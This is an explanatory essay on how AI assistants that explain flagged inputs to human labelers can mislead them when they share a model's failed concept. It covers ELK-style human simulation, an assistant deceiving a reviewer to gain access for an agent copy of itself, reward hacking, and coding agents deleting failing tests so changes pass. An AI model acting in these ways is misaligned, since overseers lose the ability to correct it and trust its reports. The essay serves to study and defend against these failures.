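# When the AI That Explains Flagged Inputs to Human Labelers Shares the Failed Concept

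## How people relabel the inputs on which a learned concept fails

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays that show a collapsed lung and X-rays that do not. In machine learning, people label examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program (the model) until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the sorting rule directly. The learned rule may differ from the one people had in mind, and the difference can stay hidden until the model is given inputs unlike its training examples. Someone then has to correct the model, usually by labeling some of the new inputs by hand and retraining it.

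An AI assistant may explain each case to the labelers. Often the assistant is the model that went wrong or a closely related one, so it may have the same fault.

### Concept mappings and how they fail

A *concept mapping* links something a model represents internally to the human concept that people want it to stand for. In a model that tells wolves from foxes, for example, an internal quantity rises for pictures people labeled "wolf", and the developers interpret that quantity as "wolf". The mapping holds as long as their interpretation is correct.

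Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine a training set in which every wolf stands on snow and every fox on grass. Training favors simple rules, and the simplest one here is to tell white backgrounds from green ones. This rule gets every training picture right but ignores the animals. They also give a real medical example, in which a classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was in fact detecting the chest tubes doctors use to treat it, which undiagnosed patients don't have.

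Both are *failed mappings*, which held on the training inputs but no longer hold on some new ones. The fault can arise after training. Franklin and colleagues point out that a stopped heart was a serviceable definition of death until surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. This can happen without any change in the model, when features of the world that used to occur together no longer do.

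Labeling more inputs of the kind already in the training data does not help, because the right rule and the wrong rule both fit those labels. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), even training on labels that are always correct does not determine whether a model learns to predict the correct label or the label a human would give, because both policies are optimal on the training data. The two policies give different labels on inputs where the human would be wrong.

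A mapping can even fail within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and found a direction in its internal activity that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. The direction also worked cleanly on science questions they had held back from the fitting. But when they told the model that today was opposite day and added a few examples, false answers landed on the "factual" side. They then fitted a new direction with opposite-day cases included. It held up on opposite day, but still flipped when they replayed a long conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, or one in which it ends up describing itself as a god.

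The inversion affected questions about the conversation's topic. Basic science questions stayed roughly where they had been, so a check with familiar questions would have found nothing wrong. The direction may never have represented truth, and perhaps tracked whatever answer suits the role the model is playing. That is quite plausible, and Lampinen and colleagues regard their results as consistent with it. But explaining the failed mapping this way does not prevent such failures. Repair may also be difficult, since training on the cases that exposed the first failure did not prevent the next.

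### Where the idea comes from

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term *model splintering* in 2020 for cases where conditions change so much that previously valid definitions and concepts no longer hold. The idea is that human concepts, except mathematical ones, are bundles of correlated features, and a label stops fitting when those features no longer occur together. The proposed remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Armstrong suggested early on that a good time for an AI to ask people for feedback is when splintering occurs.

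A company called Aligned AI tried this in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. On those levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right" call for the same behavior, so both goals earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The standard agent got it in 59.1% of the new levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a policy that just keeps moving right. The trained agent would run past the coin and jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

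Their alternative agent looked at 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward there, and produced two hypotheses about the reward. It could then show a person two pictures, one for each hypothesis, and the person would pick the one with the coin. After that single choice and some further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. Without the person's choice, it pursued the average of both hypotheses and got the coin in 65.4%.

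This is a small but useful success for human correction, though the algorithm is proprietary and the corrected agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The conditions were also about as easy as possible, because the person could see the coin, knew it was the goal, and needed no one to explain the picture.

Later work clarifies the conditions for such a correction. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied CoinRun agents that can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their investigation suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, an explanation drawn from that state could hardly mention the coin, which is what the supervisor would need to know about. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents on levels where pursuing the substitute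 goal does not achieve the true one. It assumes that the reward signal is reliable on those levels, but grants that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. Outside a game, that signal has to come from people. Armstrong's own program is still running, and *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) lists solutions to the components of the problem among the program's intended outputs.

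### What an alarm detects

People can't recheck every input by hand, so they need a way to choose which ones to check. An alarm is a procedure that picks out inputs on which a mapping may have failed, and each input it picks is a *flagged input*.

Many alarms use the classifier's own internals to measure either how far an input's features lie from those of the training inputs or how unsure the classifier is about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measures what people want to know, which is whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An alarm based on uncertainty can flag a familiar but ambiguous picture and miss a picture of something entirely new if the classifier is confident about it. In one demonstration, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks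 and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and an alarm based on feature distance scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5.

That is a particular problem for failed mappings. A model that has learned to tell white backgrounds from green ones will be confident about a wolf on grass, and its features for that picture may look much like those for any fox. An alarm works better if it uses information the classifier ignores.

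Even a perfect alarm shows only that an input is unusual. It would flag both a wolf on grass and a fox on snow, which need opposite labels. A person still has to do the main work of looking at each flagged input and labeling it.

### The repair cycle

A reviewer looks at the flagged input and gives a fresh judgment, the *relabel*. Developers add the input and its relabel to the training data and retrain the model. They then put the new version into use, the alarm keeps running, and reviewers get the next batch of flagged inputs.

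Meta built a large working version of this cycle for SAM 3, a model that outlines every object in a picture that fits a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". As *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes, a model proposed outlines, and checkers accepted or rejected them and then looked for objects the model had missed. When a picture failed that last check, people added, removed or redrew outlines, or threw out the phrase as too ambiguous to have an answer. The developers then retrained, repeating the cycle six times in one phase of the project and seven times in the next.

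At first all the checkers were human. Later the team trained AI checkers on the humans' accept-or-reject decisions, which roughly doubled the output and left people free to work on the hardest cases. People redrew the outlines in a tool that ran on SAM 1, an older model in the same series. Using a related model this way seems fairly harmless, because it helps with drawing and the person can see at once whether the line follows the bus. Using a related model to advise people on whether the object is a bus would be riskier.

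Volume is only one reason people want help. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observe in *SpecBench* that coding agents, AI systems that write software mostly on their own, already produce more code than any developer can review. Expertise is even scarcer, since most people cannot read a chest X-ray and those who can are busy with patients. Some cases are also too big for one person to take in. The largest programming task in *SpecBench* is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Flagging makes all these problems worse because it sends reviewers the unusual cases instead of the routine ones.

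So the reviewers get an *assistant*, an AI that explains flagged inputs to them. It is usually the AI already at hand, mostly for practical reasons. The team already pays for it and has cleared it to see confidential material. If the developers trained it on the organization's own records, it may be the only model with information about the subject. If the assistant is formally a separate product, it may well be a *sibling model*, one that shares its base model, training data or training method with the model that failed.

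AI developers do this too. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the report that accompanied the model's release, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations and to analyze the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, but thought the risk insignificant in this instance, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That is some reassurance about sabotage, but a failed mapping can produce a wrong explanation even if the model has no goals at all.

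### An invented example: approving software changes

Suppose a software company wants a model to learn which code changes are "safe to merge", meaning safe to add to the main version of its code. Automated tests run on each proposed change before the model decides whether to approve it. In the training data, every change that senior engineers judged safe passed all its tests, and every change they judged unsafe failed at least one. The rule "all tests pass" fits these labels perfectly and is much simpler than "safe to merge", so the model learns that rule instead.

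Then the model begins to receive code changes that edit the tests. No change in the training data did this, and an alarm that checks which files a change touches flags them. Some are innocent, as when a developer renames a function and has to update the tests that call it. Others delete the check that the new code would have failed. All tests pass in both cases, and the model approves both.

A reviewer opens a flagged code change to relabel it. The change is long, and someone else wrote the code around it. The reviewer also sees an explanation from an AI assistant, which the company trained on the same history of approvals as the model whose concept failed. The assistant writes that the change is safe because all tests pass, but they pass only because the change removed the test that would have failed.

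AI-written code can pass automated tests and still not be good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR corrected for how often they rejected human-written changes that their projects had accepted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt each. Some rejections were about style, so the share of unsafe changes was lower than half. A study by Zhao and colleagues is closer to the invented case. They gave coding agents one set of tests to work with and held back another that combined the same features in realistic use. Every leading agent could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden ones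 were often far lower. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply memorized the test inputs, and a reviewer told only that it passed the visible tests would have approved it.

The invented reviewer is getting *circular assistance*, help from an assistant whose errors on the flagged inputs come from the same failed mapping that the reviewer is there to correct. Such help may still be able to repair the mapping, since the reviewer can open the test files and the assistant could perhaps help find the deleted line. But the company brought in the assistant because reviewers do not have time to read everything, and the assistant's explanation gives this reviewer no reason to look in the test files.

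## Three ways an explaining assistant can mislead a labeler

In the software example, the assistant tells the reviewer that a change is safe because all tests pass. That explanation is misleading, but the reviewer can't tell from it what went wrong inside the assistant. There are at least three possible causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### One sentence, three causes

In *circular assistance*, the assistant lacks the right concept. It may detect that the change deleted a check, but nothing inside it links the deletion to safety.

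Such an explanation is still honest by the definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where an honest answer is the one the model itself rates most probable, whether or not it is true. The paper's example is a football referee who wrongly believes the linesmen took bribes and so overrules their correct call. An assistant can also make honest mistakes of its own. If it had learned that short changes are safe, for example, its help would be bad but not circular.

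In *human simulation*, the assistant represents internally that the new code would have failed the deleted check. But its training rewarded explanations that agreed with reviewers' conclusions, and a reviewer who skims this change will see only passing tests. The assistant therefore reports what that reviewer would conclude, that the change is safe because all tests pass.

In *deliberate deception*, the assistant represents the same fact and writes the same sentence, but does so because the reviewer's false belief would serve some goal. For example, the change might give a coding agent wider access to the company's systems, and the assistant might be a copy of that agent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines lying as making a statement one believes is false with the intention that the listener accept it as true. Human simulation need not involve that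 intention, because a model can reproduce a reviewer's likely conclusion without having any goal that depends on what the reviewer believes.

### The vault and the diamond

The idea of human simulation comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

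"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that runs a vault with a diamond inside. One part of it, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. This footage would look equally good whether the diamond stayed where it was or a thief took it and left a convincing fake.

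The predictor has to take the fake into account to predict the footage correctly in the second case, and in that sense it "knows" the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for a clear case of a model answering badly despite knowing better. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must know the answer is wrong. The third condition is most likely to be met when the model correctly predicts an event's consequences while denying that the event took place.

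In the software example, an assistant might predict the exact error message that the deleted check would have produced and still call the change safe. An assistant with the failed mapping could do this because it misunderstands the question, having the wrong concept of "safe", even though its accurate prediction makes it look as if it knows the change is unsafe.

The obvious way to extract the predictor's knowledge is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would get perfect scores on these scenes. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions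 and the predicted footage. They give the same answers on every scene that people understand, but different answers when a theft leaves no visible sign.

Human labels cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because each label records a person's judgment of what they saw. A mislabeled scene even counts against the direct translator and in favor of the human simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, then every model that does as well as possible under that feedback, in all conditions, will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. Random mistakes do less harm, because they have no pattern to learn. The proof assumes that the people and the model use the same concepts, so it applies to human simulation but hardly to circular assistance, where the problem is that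 their concepts differ.

### Honest help that falls short

Christiano and colleagues went on to look for better labels. One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the scene. If the vault's camera has a hundred software flaws, the operator knows which one their plan exploited, while an onlooker may check three others and find nothing. But a reporter could match the operator's labels by simulating an extremely thorough onlooker who checks all hundred. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

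They next propose using AI assistants to improve people's understanding. The assistants would speed up science by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining what they find. People could then label scenes they could not understand before, and simulating an unassisted person would no longer earn a perfect score. The software company hopes for much the same thing when it gives its reviewer an assistant. The assistants might mislead people, but Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants describe their results honestly and as well as they can.

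Even so, Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, but doesn't require the result to be explainable. The assistants, by contrast, have to pass on knowledge in a form people can follow, and acquiring it in that form may take far more computing power. As an illustration, they compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could well take much more computing power to train.

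ARC wanted a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the vault AI. On that budget, the assistants may be unable to explain everything the predictor uses. The reporter can then get a perfect score by simulating the best-informed person available, but it will miss whatever that person misses.

An honest assistant can fall short even when it shares no error with the failed model. Suppose a model that approves code has learned from millions of past changes that a certain arrangement of code often precedes an outage. A separately trained assistant with a good concept of safety may have no explanation to offer, and the reviewer may take the lack of one as a sign that the code is safe. Replacing an assistant that is a sibling of the failed model with an unrelated one would not solve this.

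*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, an essay whose title names two proposed ways of training such assistants, objects that the counterexample is only about cost. Someone with a diamond to protect has little reason to buy the cheapest system, and a well-designed one would give the reporter enough computing power to keep up. The objection is fair for the vault, but less reassuring for a company that brought in an assistant to save time and money.

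But the counterexample rules out more than relabeling requires, since a reviewer doesn't have to learn everything the predictor knows. In the discussion below ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra pointed out that people could understand that the diamond is no longer in the room even if the thief used technology too complicated for them to understand. Similarly, a reviewer can understand that a check no longer runs without following how the change disabled it. Honest help may well be enough for such inputs, though the reviewer would have to take the assistant's word for anything too complicated to check.

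### A dictionary that fits every label

A later objection to the whole approach is that ruling out human simulators would not be enough. The direct translator works like a dictionary that links quantities inside the predictor to human words. Even if developers could guarantee that their reporter only ever translates, the feedback would still come entirely from a human teacher, so training would select whichever dictionary is the one under which the teacher's answers are true.

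A large network contains so many quantities that more than one dictionary will probably fit the teacher's answers. One might link "diamond" to a quantity that tracks diamonds, and another to a quantity that tracks diamond-like shapes on camera. If the teacher sometimes mistakes a fake for the real thing, the second dictionary fits the answers better. More generally, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has an interpretation that makes them all true, though it may not be the one the speaker had in mind.

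In practice, training favors simple dictionaries, and varied labels eliminate many of the accidental ones. But neither helps much against a wrong dictionary that is simple and fits every label, such as one that links "safe" to "all tests pass" in the software example.

The objection therefore makes circular assistance harder to distinguish from human simulation. An assistant may accurately represent the danger in a code change and still explain the change by the wrong concept, because it uses the word "safe" for a different internal representation. The failure is in the mapping between its internal activity and its words, and the assistant is neither imitating the reviewer nor lying. A better way of reading the model might avoid this failure, if someone could find the accurate representation and identify it without relying on the old approvals.

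### Telling the failures apart

The reviewer sees the same sentence in every case. Developers can do more, because they can vary the input and look inside the model.

Suppose they show the assistant two code changes that delete the same check, one in plain view and the other through a settings file that few reviewers would open. An assistant with the failed mapping should approve both. A human simulator should object only to the visible deletion, because a reviewer would notice that one. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for the vault, but they warn that a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent. A deceptive assistant might also object only to the visible deletion, since denying it would expose the deception. The comparison is therefore better at detecting circular assistance than at telling human simulators from deceptive assistants.

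Developers can compare a model's answers with its internals to find out whether it has the knowledge at all. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small language model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the researchers had made the rest invalid with a single change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid.

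They then measured how strongly the model leaned toward "yes" over "no" on each problem, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. They scored both measures by how often each ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one, where guessing would score 0.5. The model's lean scored 0.887 and the probe scored 0.964. The model could mostly tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, but it leaned so strongly toward "yes" that its answers didn't reflect the difference. Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

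On a different task, following an ant through four to six moves on a grid, the same model again always answered "yes". Its lean scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. An assistant that lacks the concept should produce this result. The remedy is then a different assistant that doesn't share the failed mapping. Examining the old one more closely would reveal little, and checking its motives would not address the problem.

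As the logic result shows, an assistant that calls every change safe may simply have a badly placed cutoff, which is much easier to fix than human simulation or deception. Villuri and colleagues worked with artificial tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Their probes also needed training examples with correct labels. Flagged inputs lack such labels, so developers would have to train the probe on other cases and hope that it carries over. In the logic experiment, it did carry over to forms of argument that were not in its training examples.

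If a probe finds the right verdict but the assistant's reports follow what a reviewer could see, human simulation becomes the more likely explanation. Better ways of reading the model could then help. Asking the assistant again may not be enough, because *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that a model can internally rank the correct answer to a factual question perfectly but almost never produce it, even over a great many attempts.

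*Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* comes closer to the software example. It studies AI monitors that check other AIs' work for reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. On some datasets, a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words revealed more of a monitor's knowledge of reward hacking than the monitor's stated verdict did. Inspecting the monitor's written reasoning was even more useful and takes fewer resources. These results show that a verdict can leave out something the model represents, but they don't show that the models omitted it because they were simulating people.

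Another option is to change the training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it the quality of each, and then asking it in use for what an ideal evaluator would approve. This addresses the right problem, because a human simulator's fault is aiming for a fallible judge's approval. But no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the model has to extend the concept of a good evaluator beyond its examples, and that extension could fail too. Switching assistants is less promising here, because an assistant with an entirely different history may have the same fault if its developers also rewarded it for human approval.

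Testing for deception requires checking the model's motives. *The MASK Benchmark* compares a model's statements under a prompt designed to tempt it into deception with its statements under a neutral prompt, and checks that its belief is stable. For the software assistant, developers could keep the code the same and vary what is at stake, for instance by changing which agent would benefit from the approval. A human simulator's explanation should stay the same if the reviewer sees the same evidence, while a deceptive explanation might change unless the model recognizes the test.

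Concealment can also leave traces. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained some models to hint at a secret word without stating it, and tested ways for an AI auditor to uncover what such models hide. In two of the three settings, according to the paper's summary, the best methods included writing the start of the model's reply for it and having the model write the user's side of the conversation. In the third, methods that read the model's internals worked better. But the researchers had planted these secrets themselves, and a company would first have to suspect that its assistant was hiding something. If the company finds deception, it should stop using that assistant for explanations, and a copy or closely related model would be a poor replacement.

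### When the concept holds in only some contexts

Suppose a developer asks the assistant in a fresh conversation whether deleting a failing test makes a change safe, and it answers no. But in a long session with a reviewer, where every earlier approval cited passing tests, it calls a change that deletes a failing test safe. The developer may conclude that the assistant can recognize that the change is unsafe, and suspect human simulation or deception.

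Lampinen and colleagues found that what a model represents as factual can flip during a conversation. If this happens in the review session, the assistant may have no accurate representation of "safe" to report, so its explanation could be wrong without being deceptive. In another of their experiments, the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, and the representation swung back and forth. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

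The distinction still works in this mixed case, but it has to apply to an assistant in a particular conversation, not to a model in general. A test in a fresh conversation shows only what the assistant represents there, so developers need to examine the conversation in which it wrote the explanation. A probe fitted elsewhere may mislead them, because its readings can also flip. They could also ask the assistant questions with checkable answers, such as which error the deleted check would have raised. If the assistant gives the right verdict in a fresh conversation, starting a new one for each flagged input may be enough. If it is wrong there too, the company needs a different assistant.

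An assistant's answer format can matter as much as the conversation. Villuri and colleagues tested a larger model that scored 0.979 on the logic problems when it answered "yes" or "no". When it had to answer "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that did not, its score fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options, which is almost perfectly wrong. They attribute the drop to the model matching its verdicts to the wrong letters, while the verdicts themselves stayed intact. A labeling tool that asks its assistant for "A" or "B" could turn good judgments into bad advice in the same way, and asking for words instead of letters would fix this.

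## When the assistant's agreement counts as evidence

Suppose the reviewer at the software company reads a flagged change, thinks it is safe, and then sees that the assistant called it safe too. This agreement would normally be a reason for more confidence, but it may be little or no evidence of safety if the assistant has the same failed concept as the model.

### The circularity argument

To correct the model, labelers need evidence that distinguishes the intended label from the model's label. An assistant with the same failed mapping gives the model's label whether or not that label is right, so its verdict doesn't provide this evidence.

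The premise about evidence is hard to deny. Evidence separates two possibilities if it is more likely under one than under the other. A reviewer who chose labels by coin toss would sometimes be right, but nobody would want to retrain a model on those labels. Reviewers can still get evidence without the assistant, by opening the test files. The argument therefore shows at most that the assistant's verdict doesn't help, and an unhelpful verdict does harm only if reviewers give it weight.

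The premise about the assistant holds only for an exact copy of the model or a sibling whose mapping fails in the same way on every flagged input. Many siblings probably fail differently on some inputs. One that started from the same base model but saw more examples may have learned another sign of danger and may object to a few of the unsafe changes that the model approves, in which case its verdict carries a little information.

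The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to the verdict. An explanation can also mention facts that the reviewer can check, and these can be evidence even if the verdict is not. The remaining question is how much evidence a verdict provides when it is almost the same for safe and unsafe changes.

### A guru and his followers

Philosophers have studied this problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether laypeople who can't judge a dispute for themselves should side with the larger group of experts. Often they shouldn't. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing it from a thousand followers.

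Goldman's proof uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. If an expert X believes a claim, the ratio is

P(X believes it, if it is true) ÷ P(X believes it, if it is false).

A ratio of 1 means that X's belief is no evidence at all, and the further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the support. If a second expert Y agrees, the combined ratio is the one above multiplied by

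P(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, if X does and it is false).

A blind follower always agrees with X, whether the claim is true or false, so this second ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

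Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. This can happen in two ways. Y may have reached the belief by a separate route, like a second eyewitness or a scientist with a different experiment. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, thought of objections that X never considered, and agreed only after finding answers to them.

A sibling model isn't a follower in the ordinary sense and may never have seen the other model's output, but that doesn't make its agreement count for more. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex at a glance, each right 90% of the time. One person uses the first method and judges a chicken female, while millions use the second and judge it male. If nobody misapplies a method, the chicken is as likely to be female as male, because the millions were bound to agree. They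 count as one opinion even if each discovered the method alone.

Barnett concludes that the agreement's value as evidence depends on whether someone could have predicted it. The software company can use this as a test. If its developers can predict the assistant's verdict on a flagged change from the model's verdict, a reviewer who knows one learns nothing from the other.

### The software example in numbers

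Suppose the alarm flags 1,000 changes, of which 600 are safe. The reviewer judges 80% of the safe changes and 30% of the unsafe ones to be safe. The company can choose between two assistants. One was trained separately from the failed model and classifies 90% of safe changes and 20% of unsafe ones as safe. The other is closely related to the failed model and classifies 95% of safe changes and 90% of unsafe ones as safe. Assume for now that each assistant's errors are independent of the reviewer's.

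| Changes | Safe | Unsafe | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged changes | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Reviewer reads as safe | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| Reviewer and separate assistant both say "safe" | 432 | 24 | 95% |
| Reviewer and sibling both say "safe" | 456 | 108 | 81% |

The separate assistant's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 20, or 4.5, and raises the reviewer's confidence from 80% to about 95%. The sibling's agreement has a ratio of 95 to 90, or about 1.06, and raises it only to about 81%. The sibling is better at recognizing safe changes, but its agreement is nearly worthless because it also calls 90% of unsafe changes safe.

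The sibling's rare objections are more informative than its agreement. Of the 600 changes that the reviewer reads as safe, it objects to 24 that are safe and 12 that are unsafe, so an objection lowers the reviewer's confidence that a change is safe from 80% to 67%. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer to disregard the sibling's agreement but recheck any change it objects to.

It is dangerous to treat the sibling as an independent judge as good as the separate assistant. A reviewer who does this will be 95% confident in each of the 564 changes that both call safe, and will expect about 30 of them to be unsafe, but 108 are. The mistake is easy to make because the sibling may have an excellent record on ordinary changes, where passing tests and safety go together, but that record doesn't show how well it judges the flagged ones.

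Even the separate assistant's agreement is weaker evidence if the same changes fool both it and the reviewer. Suppose it still says "safe" on 20% of unsafe changes overall, but on half of the 120 that the reviewer misreads. Then they wrongly agree on 60 unsafe changes instead of 24, and the reviewer's confidence should be 88%, not 95%. Goldman's second ratio is therefore based on how Y behaves when X already believes the claim, because Y's general record is not enough.

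### When a dependent opinion still counts

Another philosopher, David Coady, objected in 2006 that a follower's agreement can be evidence. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, explains the objection with a weather forecast. Sensible people who know a forecaster's record may simply repeat the forecast. They are bad at forecasting, but they may be good at judging forecasters, so their trust in this one is a reason to trust the forecast. Coady thinks Goldman wrongly assumed that a follower's agreement leaves a claim's probability unchanged.

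Coady is right about the example, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right 50% of the time), and cold and mild days are equally common. If the forecaster predicts cold, the chance of cold is 70%. Now suppose the prediction is repeated by a neighbor who adopts the forecasts of 80% of good forecasters and 20% of worthless ones. The forecaster is now 80% likely to be good, so the chance of cold rises to 82%.

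But the neighbor in this example doesn't meet Goldman's definition of a non-discriminating reflector. Good forecasters make more true predictions, so the neighbor is more likely to repeat a true prediction than a false one (59% against 30%). Goldman's mathematics therefore still holds, and Coady found a third way for a dependent opinion to pass the test. This matters for human experts, who usually choose whom to follow.

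A sibling model, by contrast, agrees with the failed model because of how the developers trained it, not because it assessed the failed model's reliability and chose to trust it. The company's engineers may have assessed the model's reliability before they adopted it, but if so, they tested it on familiar inputs. Barnett also points out that in cases like Coady's, the evidence comes from the favorable assessment. Someone who already knows that the neighbor trusts the forecaster learns nothing more when the neighbor repeats the forecast. In the same way, a reviewer who already knows that the engineers approved the model learns nothing more when a sibling repeats its verdict.

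Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 by arguing that even a completely dependent opinion adds support if the person who holds it was critical in adopting it. Barnett replies with a story about a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answers but double-checks them, with a 50% chance of catching and correcting each mistake. If Beth is right five times out of six and Chad never spoils a right answer, his agreement raises confidence in an answer from 83% to 91%. Agreement from a student as good as Beth who worked alone would raise it to 96%. But if Chad's double-checking never changes anything, his agreement is no better evidence than if he had copied blindly.

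A company might likewise ask the sibling to double-check the model's approvals. That could catch slips, such as a failed test the model overlooked, but not a change that deletes a test if the sibling uses the same concept of "safe" as the model.

Barnett points out that dependence belongs to particular opinions, not to their sources. A sibling can therefore be worthless on changes that delete tests but worth consulting on changes to the payment code. Barnett also notes that if two judges have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes on the same cases, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between equally reliable judges whose errors are unrelated. The ideal assistant would therefore be good at judging the unsafe changes that the reviewer tends to misread.

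The philosopher Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, offers a proof that agreement among experts is more reliable when they are more independent, other things being equal. The proof compares two groups of experts. Each expert in one group is as likely to accept a claim as their counterpart in the other, but the members of one group influence each other more and so agree more often. If both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true, agreement in the more independent group is stronger evidence that the claim is true.

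The proof is valid, but Wright (2024) objects that its conclusion depends entirely on the last assumption. Suppose two fairly independent experts both accept 45 claims, of which 40 are true (89%), and two experts who influence each other both accept 50. On Dellsén's assumption, 40 of those 50 are true, so all the extra agreement is on falsehoods and the share of truths is 80%. If each pair instead agrees on five falsehoods, the second pair's share is 90% and the result reverses. Independence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a larger share of the agreed claims is true, because that also depends on how many of the extra claims are true.

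When a mapping has failed, the sibling's extra agreement is mostly on unsafe changes, because those are where its concept is wrong. Wright adds that experts can form their opinions independently and still share a perspective, in which case asking ten of them is like checking the same evidence ten times. So it isn't enough for the company to hide the model's verdict from the assistant.

A reviewer who knows nothing about the assistant's history probably shouldn't assume that it is independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman a rule that would allow this kind of assumption until someone shows otherwise, but Goldman rejected it because people in the same field so often take their opinions from the same third parties. His objection is probably even stronger for AI models, which often share base models and training data in ways that reviewers can't see.

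The circularity argument therefore holds in a weaker form. A verdict from an assistant with the failed mapping is evidence only to the extent that the assistant is more likely to give that verdict when it is correct than when it is wrong, on inputs of this kind and given what the reviewer already knows. Sharing the failed mapping makes those two probabilities similar, and a good record on familiar inputs doesn't show how similar. The assistant's agreement is thus a poor reason to relabel an input, though in some cases it still has some value as evidence.

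### When agreement piles up

A company that doesn't trust a single opinion may collect several. If five siblings all say "safe" and the reviewer treats them as independent, each as good as the separate assistant in the example, the reviewer's confidence rises from 80% to 99.99%. But if the five always give the same verdict, the correct figure is still 81%.

In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (November 2026) proposed a system for this problem. Given a label from a person or AI, the system can accept it, ask another judge to inspect it, or obtain a new label, which replaces the old one if they differ. It can also send the case to a more reliable arbiter or leave it unresolved. Each judgment carries a penalty, as does each wrong or missing label at the end, and the system tries to minimize the expected total.

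JABER estimates together whether the label is right and whether the judges share a bias on this case. For example, an annotator may have preferred the longer of two answers, and the judges who inspect that choice may also prefer long answers. JABER assigns a probability to each combination (right label with bias, right label without it, and so on) and updates all of them after every judgment. It assumes that any bias stays the same for the whole case.

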